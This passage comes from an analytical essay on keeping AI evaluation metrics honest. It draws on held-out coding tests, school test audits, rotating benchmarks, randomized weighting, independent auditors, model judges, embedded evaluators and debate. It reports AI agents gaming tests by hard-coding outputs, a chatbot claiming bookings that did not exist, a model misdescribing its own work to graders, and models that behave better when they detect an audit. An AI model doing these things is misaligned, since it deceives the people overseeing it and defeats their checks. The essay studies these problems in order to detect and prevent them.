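Programming offers a direct test of how well held-out questions expose gaming. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave AI agents 154 hard contest problems, each with test cases, and made it easy to cheat, for example by copying the expected outputs into the program or editing the file that ran the tests. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents.

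Nine of the problems were ambiguous or had faulty tests. On the other 145, three commercial agents, running models released in 2025, produced eight programs that passed the visible tests with a shortcut instead of a general solution. Two contained hard-coded answers. The other six used rules of thumb that happened to work on the visible tests, such as handling small inputs properly and returning the same output for all large ones. The hidden tests caught both hard-coded programs but only three of the other six.

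The hidden tests missed three dishonest programs because the original test cases were poorly chosen. The hidden cases came from the same collection as the visible ones, so a rule of thumb that worked on the visible cases also worked on the hidden ones. The hidden tests also flagged four honest programs that were too slow or had missed an unusual case.

GPT-5 did better on these problems by reading the programs. It raised one false alarm and, as far as the researchers know, missed no gaming, although they didn't check every program by hand. A judge that reads the code can notice a shortcut that no test case exposes. Gabor and colleagues caution that contest programs are probably easier to judge than large software projects, where other researchers have had less success with such judges.

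Keeping some of an epistemic metric's questions out of training will catch a chatbot that has memorized answers, but evaluators need a different kind of audit to catch one that has learned a misleading style of answering.

### Audit tests in schools

American education has a longer record of comparing a high-stakes metric with an audit. States judge schools by state tests, so teachers have a strong reason to prepare pupils for them. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to samples of pupils, has no such consequences for individual schools.

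Scores on the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) rose dramatically in the 1990s. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, RAND, 2000) compared these gains with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). On NAEP's fourth-grade mathematics test, Texas pupils had improved significantly more than pupils nationally, but less than they had on TAAS. The TAAS gains therefore probably included some real improvement and some that did not extend beyond the state's own test.

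RAND had already investigated the same problem in Kentucky, where *The Validity of Gains in Scores* examined whether large gains on the state's test reflected real learning or inflated scores. RAND's Texas paper cites it among earlier research on how high-stakes testing can distort scores.

A comparison with another test in Texas looks much worse. The share of tenth-graders who passed TAAS rose from 52% in 1994 to 72% in 1998, but Haney found in *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education* that the share of students passing all three parts of a college-readiness test fell from 65.2% to 43.3% between 1994 and 1997. This doesn't prove that the TAAS gains were false, because the two tests had different purposes and the mix of students taking the college test may have changed. Haney had also been an expert witness in a lawsuit against the Texas testing programme. Toenjes and Dworkin (2002) disputed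 his account of the rise in pass rates in *Are Increasing Test Scores in Texas Really a Myth*.

Researchers looking at the same audit test can disagree about what its results mean. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes how one team at RAND celebrated Texas's gains on NAEP, while Klein's team called them small and similar to gains nationwide. The Klein team's paper came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which Texas's governor was a candidate. A company should therefore decide before running an audit how large a gap between the trained metric and the audit would count as a failure.

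Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton (2001), in *Toward a Framework for Validating Gains Under High-Stakes Conditions*, explain that the usual ways of validating a test are inadequate for judging gains under high stakes. A pupil whose score rises after months of practice on a state's test may not have learned as much as the rise suggests, even if the state has shown that pupils who do well on its test also do well on others.

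### After a failed audit

NAEP could reveal that state scores exaggerated pupils' progress, but it couldn't stop teachers from preparing for the state test. An audit of a chatbot likewise can't stop training from favouring whatever earns a high score. It only gives the company a chance to notice when that harms users, and the company could lose that chance if the model detects the audit and behaves better during it.

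If auditors reveal exactly which answers failed, developers can fix those answers and resubmit the chatbot, which amounts to training on the audit by hand. But developers may not know what to improve if they are told nothing. A sensible compromise is for auditors to keep the questions secret and describe the problem in general terms, for instance that the chatbot overstates its confidence about medicines, so that developers have to look for the problem in their own data.

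An audit also needs the power to stop a release. In the example at the start, only 18% of chatbots pass, so the company would need between five and six attempts on average to get one that does. If it can afford only three, there is a 55% chance that all three will fail, leaving it with no budget and under pressure to release something. If its policy is to release the third chatbot even if it fails, a released chatbot has a 23% chance of being good, compared with 50% if the company releases only chatbots that pass. If it releases the first one whatever the result, the chance is 10%, the same as with no audit.

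## Changing the test over time

After a few audits, a company can roughly predict the questions in the next one, even if evaluators keep them secret. Evaluators can respond by replacing the questions, reweighting the measures, or redefining what they measure, each of which defeats a different kind of gaming.

| What changes | Gaming it defeats | Gaming it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Memorizing answers | A style that earns undeserved points on any question |
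| Weights | Working only on the measure that is cheapest to raise | Tricks that raise every measure |
| Definition | Exploiting a flaw in one way of measuring | Flaws that the old and new methods share |

If a confident tone raises scores undeservedly, it will still do so on new questions. Changing the weights of the component scores won't help either if the tone raises them all equally. The evaluator then has to change the metric's definition, for instance by testing what users believe instead of asking them to rate the answers.

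### Benchmarks that refresh their questions

The clearest evidence that new questions expose memorization comes from programming contests. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects contest problems and records the date of each, so evaluators can limit a test to problems newer than the model's training data. One of DeepSeek's models solved about 60% of the problems that the website LeetCode published in May 2023, but almost none of those from September. Codestral, from the French company Mistral, solved 36.5% of problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones. Several other models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3, showed no drastic change, and scores on problems from another site, AtCoder, stayed fairly steady.

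Scores can also drop because later problems are harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) corrects for this by comparing against models whose training data extends past the newest problem. No problem is new to these models, so if they also do worse on the later problems, those problems are probably harder. After this correction, DeepSeek-V3's advantage on problems from before its training cutoff was about five percentage points, small enough to be due to chance.

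*Test of Time* (2025) used a language model to reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on the newer problems than on the older ones, but this drop disappeared after the rewording. If the newer problems had been harder, they should have stayed harder, so the models had probably recognised the older problems' wording. The result also suggests that a benchmark made by rewording old problems can look free of memorization even if models have seen the solutions.

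Refreshing a benchmark works only while someone keeps doing it. In September 2026, *USA* (2026) still used a LiveCodeBench release whose problems end in April 2025. If a model's training data is more recent than that, it could include every problem in the release.

In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to a broader test that includes mathematics, reasoning and data analysis. They planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month and to keep the new ones private for a month. After two updates, average scores had fallen by about 1.2%, and the rankings had hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.997 between successive versions.

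These figures are weak evidence about memorization. About 78% of the questions in the latest version came from the original, so the rankings were bound to be similar. The organisers also prefer to replace the easiest tasks, which lowers scores whether or not models have memorized anything. LiveBench has since grown, and *Position* (2026) analysed its results for 58 models on 21 datasets.

ForecastBench makes memorization impossible by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Each round has 500 questions, half from forecasting platforms and half generated from databases such as share prices. But some strategies work on any question. The prompt for each platform question includes the market's current probability. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that a forecaster who just submitted this number would score 70.9, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight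 scores 100. Three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no higher. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 68.1 with the market's probability and 51.5 without it.

A copied market probability may serve a user well, since markets are fairly accurate. But most questions people ask chatbots have no market, and a score earned by copying is a poor predictor of how well a model would answer them.

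### When to announce what a test will cover

Most tests can cover only some of what matters, so evaluators have to decide whether to reveal what a test will cover. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares this with policing a road. If the police announce where they will be, drivers slow down only there. If the police keep it secret, drivers slow down everywhere or nowhere, depending on whether the risk of a fine outweighs the time they save by speeding.

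A test that covers 20 of 100 subjects works the same way. Suppose improving a chatbot on a tested subject is worth 10 to its developer, and improving it on an untested one is worth nothing. If the evaluator keeps the list secret, each subject has a one-in-five chance of being on the test, so improving the chatbot on any one subject is worth 2 on average.

| Cost of improving on one subject | Subjects improved if announced | Subjects improved if secret |
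|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 |

Lazear concludes that evaluators should announce the exact requirements to those who find learning hard, but that secrecy works better for those who find it easy. The result depends on the size of the reward. If success on a tested subject were worth 30, the secret test would motivate both developers, because each subject would be worth 6 on average.

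A large AI company can often improve a model on many subjects with one change in training, which is a reason to keep the tested subjects secret. A small company that has to pay specialists to check each medical topic may need to know which topics will be tested. An evaluator can also announce a few subjects where mistakes are especially dangerous, such as drug interactions, and choose the rest at random.

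### Tossing a coin for the weights

Evaluators can also publish everything they measure but leave the weights uncertain. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) traces this idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that civil service candidates should not know which part of the syllabus an exam would test. In 2004, other writers proposed more randomness to stop English hospitals from gaming their published targets.

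Suppose a developer has 100 days to improve a chatbot. Each day's work adds either 1 point to the chatbot's sourcing score or 0.8 points to its calibration score. If the developer is rewarded for the average of the two scores, it will spend every day on sourcing, because that raises the average faster.

Suppose the evaluator now tosses a coin after the work is finished to decide which score determines the whole reward. A developer who cares only about the average reward will still work only on sourcing, since a day there adds 0.5 to the expected reward and a day on calibration adds 0.4. But that developer has a 50% chance of getting nothing. A risk-averse developer, for whom each doubling of the reward is equally valuable, will spend 50 days on each.

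| Reward | Developer | Sourcing points | Calibration points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of both scores | Either | 100 | 0 |
| Coin toss | Indifferent to risk | 100 | 0 |
| Coin toss | Risk-averse | 50 | 40 |

If the evaluator knew how much effort each task takes the company, it could give calibration 25% more weight and make a day on either task equally rewarding. But a rival company might find calibration easier, and the same weights would lead it to ignore sourcing. The coin toss makes both companies divide their time, and the evaluator doesn't need to know which task each finds easier.

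The coin toss also has drawbacks. The developer gains 90 points in total instead of 100, so users benefit only if they need both qualities. Its reward falls from a guaranteed 50 to either 50 or 40, so the evaluator may have to offer more to get the same effort.

Ederer and colleagues prove similar results in a more general model. A published scheme does better than a random one if the evaluator knows which task is easier for the developer, if the developer isn't risk-averse enough, or if the evaluator doesn't care enough about balance. Randomizing is most likely to help when the developer only slightly prefers one task, is strongly risk-averse, and faces measurement errors that are small or highly correlated.

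Their comparison includes only published schemes that add up weighted scores. They acknowledge that a more complex published rule could do better, but think such rules are hard to explain. But one of these rules, basing the reward on the worse of the two scores, is quite simple. In the example, it would lead the developer to aim for about 44 points on each, with no randomness. Its drawback, as with any minimum, is that one badly designed metric can decide the result.

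Companies may well be risk-averse about public leaderboards, since a terrible result can hurt them more than a good one helps, but training algorithms generally are not. Standard reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward, so randomly switching between two measures has roughly the same effect as averaging them. This may partly explain why ignoring random parts of a rubric mostly slowed overoptimization in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

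### Comparing scores from different years

When a test changes, a higher score may mean a better chatbot or an easier test. This makes it harder to compare scores from different releases of LiveBench. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that comparisons within a release are fair because each release has a fixed set of tasks and fixed rules for judging them.

ForecastBench has had this problem with its human baseline. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. But the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts for question difficulty, and concedes that the comparison "grows less reliable over time". Good Judgment's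 *Not So Fast* objected to comparing AI systems that keep improving with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is reasonable.

Dominus found that the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. The formula is

score = 100 × (1 − √(C + A))

Here A is the forecaster's average Brier score minus the market's on the same questions, and C is the market's average Brier score on all the benchmark's resolved questions from the platforms. The superforecasters' A stayed at −0.017, so they did slightly better than the market. But C rose from about 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions entered the pool, and this increase alone lowered their score. Dominus recommends quoting A, which avoids this problem.

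The usual remedy in education is to keep some questions from the old test, known as anchor items. Suppose a chatbot scores 70% one year and its successor scores 70% on a new test the next. If the original got 70% on the shared questions and the successor got 76%, the successor is probably better and the new questions are harder. This reasoning fails if the successor has memorized the shared questions, so evaluators have to keep anchor items secret for years.

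AI evaluators have a better option because they can run old models on the new test. White and colleagues keep 40 to 50 models on the leaderboard and planned to run them on about 200 questions each month. This works as long as companies keep the old models available. A test of users' beliefs would cost more to repeat, since each model needs a new group of users. ForecastBench's human baseline also takes effort to renew, and the institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

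### Secret rules and predictable changes

A developer that loses points under an unannounced rule can fairly call the rule arbitrary, and users can't inspect a secret rule. In its plan for tracking the reliability of public figures, Forethought acknowledges that methods people can audit are probably essential for trust.

Evaluators can answer much of this complaint by publishing the test after using it, as LiveBench does with its questions. Random weights require even less secrecy. In Ederer and colleagues' scheme, everyone knows both possible formulas and the odds, but not how the coin toss will land. An evaluator could publish a list of possible methods, pick one at random after companies submit their models, and then release the questions and scores.

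Developers would prepare for everything on the list, and they could eventually work out most of it from past tests even if nobody published it. American teachers seem to have done something similar after the No Child Left Behind Act required states to test pupils every year, concentrating on what the test usually covered. *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era* (2014) found that pupils did better on questions about standards that had made up more of the state test in earlier years. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* complains that developers can now prepare for ForecastBench's database questions because they know the format and sources.

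How much it matters that developers prepare for a test depends on how varied the test is. Preparing for every kind of question users ask makes a chatbot better, while preparing for a few templates may make it good only at those. If an evaluator rotates among the same five methods for long enough, developers will prepare for all five, and the rotation will work much like a portfolio of five metrics.

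### Mixing up the methods

Forethought suggests that people running its epistemic virtue evals should "sometimes mix up the evaluation methods" to make gaming harder. This is good advice, but it should apply differently to different parts of the suite. For calibration, new questions are enough. Changing a proper scoring rule would make scores harder to compare and do little to prevent gaming, because the rule already rewards honest forecasts.

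The flip tests for sycophancy need more variety. A model could learn to ignore an opinion that begins with "I think" but still flatter a user whose politics are obvious from an earlier message. Evaluators should therefore vary both the topic and how the user reveals their view. The tests of clarity and precision probably need the most change, since they rely on a grader's judgment.

Irregular changes are hard for companies to prepare for, but they also let an evaluator switch methods when it dislikes the results, or be suspected of doing so. Drawing lots to choose the method would reduce both the opportunity and the suspicion. Evaluators should also use the old and new methods side by side for at least one round. If a chatbot ranks second under the old method and ninth under the new one, its company may have gamed the old method, or the new method may measure something different. Experts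 could often tell which by reading a sample of the chatbot's answers.

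## Graders independent of the developer

Choosing a test method at random does little good if the developer being tested hired the person who makes the draw. An independent grader is the obvious remedy, but a grader can depend on a developer in several ways.

| Independence of | What it requires | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | The developer doesn't choose, pay or dismiss the grader | The grader inflates scores to keep the work |
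| Error | The grader and the chatbot tend to make different mistakes | The grader marks the chatbot's mistakes as correct |
| Information | The grader sees more than the chatbot's answers | The grader approves answers that only look right |

A grader needs both financial independence from the developer and evidence from outside the conversation. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, a chatbot learned to report travel bookings that didn't exist. A grader with no financial ties to the developer would probably still have approved those replies after reading only the conversation. The booking tool's log would have shown that the bookings didn't exist, but a grader who needed the developer's business might not have reported it.

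A company can bias its published score even if every grader is honest, by hiring several graders and publishing only the highest score. It can't do this if someone else assigns it one grader at random.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on graders' financial independence comes from factory audits. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chooses and pays. Under rules that looked strict, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report.

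Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the audit system was largely corrupt. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

With the state's pollution regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers made four changes:

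- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they tied pay to how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

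Under the old system, auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the repeat readings, and 29% falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80% and raised auditors' readings, relative to the repeat readings, by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, which closed 50% to 70% of the gap. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring more honest people.

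In a survey about six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The reductions were concentrated among the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties if reports were accurate, because the regulator reserved those penalties for readings far above the limit.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed, though Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They argue that the changes depend on each other, because a plant could still bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat readings, and without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor business.

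The financial arrangements could carry over to AI quite directly. Companies could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign graders and have a second team recheck a sample of their work. The conflict of interest seems to arise outside Gujarat too, for example in credit ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake.

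The rechecks would be harder to apply to chatbots. When two competent teams measure sulphur dioxide at the same chimney with the same equipment, a large gap between their readings suggests that one team is wrong. But teams judging whether a chatbot's answer misled someone can disagree in good faith, or agree because they share a misconception. The nearest equivalent to the chimney measurement is testing users' beliefs against an answer key, which works only for questions that have one.

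Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity. A grader that can only publish a bad score may have much less effect on what a company does, especially if few customers read it. Gujarat also had plenty of auditors, with 42 firms taking part in the first year. Far fewer organizations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, so there would be few to assign at random.

### AI models as graders

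Developers often use language models as judges, but a judge from the same family as the chatbot it grades tends to make the same errors. The two models have probably learned from much of the same text, so a myth common in that text can mislead both.

Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 100 claims are false and the judge never rejects a true claim. A judge whose weaknesses differ from the chatbot's might accept two of the false claims and report 92% accuracy. A judge built on the same model as the chatbot might accept seven and report 97%. If the developer then trains the chatbot until that judge accepts every claim, those seven errors can remain while the reported accuracy rises to 100%. Asking the same judge ten times would hardly help, because it would tend to miss the same errors each time.

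Choosing a judge from another company reduces the problem but may not remove it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models are by how much their mistakes overlap. Model judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities increased.

Model judges also have biases about style. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier research showing that they can favour longer answers, their own answers, and answers in a particular position on the page. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that judges including GPT-4o marked answers down for expressing uncertainty. This is a serious flaw in a grader for an epistemic metric, because a chatbot trained on its scores would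 learn to drop the caveats that keep readers from becoming overconfident.

Model judges agree with experts more on some tasks than on others. Hackenburg and colleagues' model judge agreed closely with professional fact-checkers about the accuracy of individual claims. Judging whole answers in a specialized field seems harder. Szymanski and colleagues (2025) asked dietitians and mental health experts which of two answers was better. The dietitians agreed with a model judge 68% of the time, and the mental health experts agreed with it 64% of the time.

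Quan and colleagues tested six models, mostly small or cheap ones, on a more adversarial task. The models read up to 5,021 transcripts and estimated the chance that each contained reward hacking, in which an AI satisfies an evaluation without doing the intended task. Among the models that read all 5,021, the best two were right about 93% of the time, but the best four were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on two collections of long transcripts in which an AI used tools.

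The judges also made different mistakes. GPT-5 Nano wrongly flagged 35% of the honest transcripts, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged only 2%. In cases of tampering with the code that computed the reward, GPT-5 Nano was right 58% of the time and four other judges were right at least 98% of the time. GPT-5 Nano would add some independent errors to a panel, mostly because it makes so many errors, but different mistakes are useful only if the judges are also accurate.

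These results provide little evidence about whether a model can spot a persuasive wrong answer, because the transcripts contained no cases of sycophancy. The benchmark covers sycophancy only with multiple-choice questions.

More information doesn't help every judge either. When Quan and colleagues removed the graded AI's written reasoning from the transcripts, a small Qwen model's score for telling hacks from honest work rose from 0.78 to 0.85, while a stronger model's fell from 0.98 to 0.95. The score is the chance that a judge finds a randomly chosen hack more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest transcript. The reasoning may have distracted or misled the weaker judge but given the stronger one useful evidence.

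### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies, mainly to get more information. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, would gain work if companies embedded evaluators, but the argument is sound. A grader who sees only the released chatbot can't tell which candidate versions the company rejected or what it rewarded in training.

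In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian news article, that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Сизов adds that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built.

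METR had already shown that it would criticize Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) said that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. Among other faults, the report had counted a missing survey response as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. An outsider who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed the weak argument for it.

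Graders with more access can also reach a different conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on a private version of a later report and other confidential data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

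Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind such verdicts. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a much broader right than it had described three weeks earlier. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only to the extent that METR is independent.

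OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce, and Goodfire. The last two study how models behave and what happens inside them. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure periods, which can delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its own terms in unusual detail and states that its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms.

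| Arrangement | What the evaluator can publish | What the company can redact | What the evaluator can say about limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, October terms | Its own risk assessments | Information in categories agreed in advance | Whether it thinks a redaction is justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Two reports | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
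| Transluce at OpenAI | Results on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than the company's managers will see findings that the public can't. But OpenAI approves each staff member Transluce sends and decides which requests for more access to grant. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

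NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports further complaints. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

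### Who pays and who can end the arrangement

These arrangements make graders more financially independent than Gujarat's old system did, but much less so than the reformed one. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. It can afford this because donors support it, and in August 2026 it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either, although OpenAI is covering its computing costs.

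An evaluator that takes no money from a company may still need its goodwill. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* admits that the need for good relations with companies affected some of its judgment calls, though METR stands by its conclusions. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, citing METR's small staff, its social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic's power to revoke its access. That verdict seems too harsh, since METR has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. But the power to revoke access is the closest thing in these agreements to a Gujarat plant's power to dismiss its auditor, and no outside body can overrule a decision to use it.

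Anthropic has conceded part of this argument. It is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but says pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Pooled funding was one of the four changes in Gujarat.

None of the work that METR, Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire has announced with these companies measures whether users end up with more accurate beliefs. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Transluce's pilot comes closest. It will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and manipulation, but it will study the tests and the models rather than users. An evaluator with this kind of access could compare users' ratings of a chatbot with a test of what those users believe, which outsiders can't do at scale.

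### When an honest score becomes a target

An honest grader can give a company more reason to game the test. When a plant in Gujarat could buy a good report, it had no need to clean up just for the audit. Plants knew in advance when auditors would visit, so they could run their pollution controls that day and switch them off afterwards. Duflo and colleagues thought plants with honest auditors would, if anything, do this more. The later survey suggests that those plants also made real reductions, but honest auditing alone couldn't guarantee that.

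The same can happen to an independent score that drives sales. Chatbot Arena's voters don't work for the companies they judge, but companies still tested many variants and published the best result. If hospitals bought chatbots based on a trusted accuracy score, developers who couldn't influence the grader would train their models to suit its questions and preferences. Financially independent graders therefore also need the protections any audit needs, such as secret questions and unannounced checks.

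An independent grader also needs a good method, and for many questions about AI none exists. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature, since researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She notes that it is hard to tell whether a company's training simply taught its models to game alignment benchmarks. She proposes making the evidence public, so that other researchers can criticize it and standards can develop. Graders have somewhat better methods for epistemic metrics, at least for questions with an answer key.

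### Helping a grader who knows less than the system

A system can still fool a well-paid, honest grader if it knows more about the subject. Several methods reduce the grader's disadvantage by making the task easier, without requiring the grader to become an expert.

One approach is to split an answer into claims and check them separately, as Forethought's precision test would. Checking a sample may be enough. If 4 of the 40 claims in a report are false, checking a random 8 (20%, as in Gujarat) has a 61% chance of finding at least one. Quan and colleagues cite evidence that a model judge can do better by first extracting the relevant parts of a transcript and then evaluating those than by judging the whole transcript at once. The weakness of this approach is that an answer can mislead by what it leaves out even when every claim in it is true.

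Access to sources helps graders assess claims they couldn't otherwise judge. A reader with no medical training can often tell whether a cited page supports what the chatbot attributes to it. Access helps less when the page is wrong or omits relevant evidence.

A third way is to have another AI argue against the answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this on questions about long passages that the judges couldn't read. Two models that could read the passage argued for opposing answers, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Wen and colleagues had worried that a more persuasive model would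 mislead people, but in a debate a persuasive opponent can win by exposing the error.

How much debate helps a judge depends on what the judge is missing. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that debate helped weaker model judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. On other tasks, such as mathematics, debate gave mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone. A debater can settle what a text says by quoting it, but a judge who can't follow a proof may not be able to follow an objection to it either.

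Both experiments used models that are now old and questions with known answers. When the answer isn't known, two debaters built on the same model may make the same mistake, and then neither will challenge it. Developers should therefore choose a critic whose mistakes differ from the chatbot's and give it access to evidence the chatbot didn't select.

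## Whether resistance lasts as systems become more capable

A critic that catches a chatbot's mistakes today may miss those of its successor. Gao and colleagues compared two language models, one five times the size of the other, and found that the larger one exploited its proxy hardly any sooner, but both were far weaker than current models. A metric that resists gaming only because systems are too weak to find its flaws will eventually stop working. Resistance that comes from something else, such as how developers train the system, could last much longer.

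### Why resistance might decay

More capable models search better. Suppose that one answer in a hundred gets an undeserved high score on any given metric in a portfolio of four, and that the metrics' errors are independent. Then only one answer in 100 million gets an undeserved high score on all four, and a best-of-n search through 10,000 answers will almost certainly miss it. But a model that can predict which answers the metrics reward can write such an answer deliberately instead of sampling at random, so the independence of the errors no longer gives any protection.

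Stronger models can also be more convincing when they are wrong. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an example from an informal test. Automated graders had marked some of the work of Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, as cheating. The model's explanations led peralice to think at first that the graders had bugs, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

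Human attention doesn't increase as models become more capable. Li and colleagues warned that AI writers on X could produce more notes than volunteers have time to rate properly. They also pointed out that X had calibrated its scoring algorithm on notes written by people.

A capable model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better until the test ends. This would make an audit less reliable even if its questions had never leaked.

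### Why it might not

Graders benefit from the same advances. Quan and colleagues first tested off-the-shelf models as detectors of reward hacking. They then trained a detector on some collections of transcripts and tested it on one they had held out. In five of six cases, training improved the detector's judgment of the held-out collection, so some of what it learned about reward hacking carried over to unfamiliar material.

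A grader also has advantages that don't depend on being more capable than the system. It can take longer, look up sources and concentrate on a small sample. But when the system is the most capable model available, the only grader of equal ability may be a copy of it or a closely related model, which will tend to share its mistakes.

Gaming also becomes less attractive as honest work gets easier. In the earlier example, a developer could raise a chatbot's rating by one point with three days' work on sourcing or one day's work on tone. If better models cut the sourcing work to half a day and leave the tone work at one day, the developer will choose sourcing even if the rating is the only metric. If they cut both by the same proportion, tone will still take less time.

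AI agents seem to respond to difficulty in a similar way. In Gabor and colleagues' experiment, three commercial agents hard-coded answers in 4 of 435 attempts at properly written programming problems, and in 9 of 27 attempts at problems that were ambiguous or had faulty tests. Some of the flawed problems were practically impossible to pass honestly. A model that can solve more problems honestly should therefore have less reason to cheat.

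A more capable system's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Suppose users ask a chatbot 100 questions and approve every correct answer and some of the wrong ones.

| Chatbot | Correct answers | Chance that users approve a wrong answer | Wrong answers approved | Share of approved answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 60 | 25% | 10 | 14% |
| Newer, same questions | 90 | 60% | 6 | 6% |
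| Newer, harder questions | 70 | 60% | 18 | 20% |

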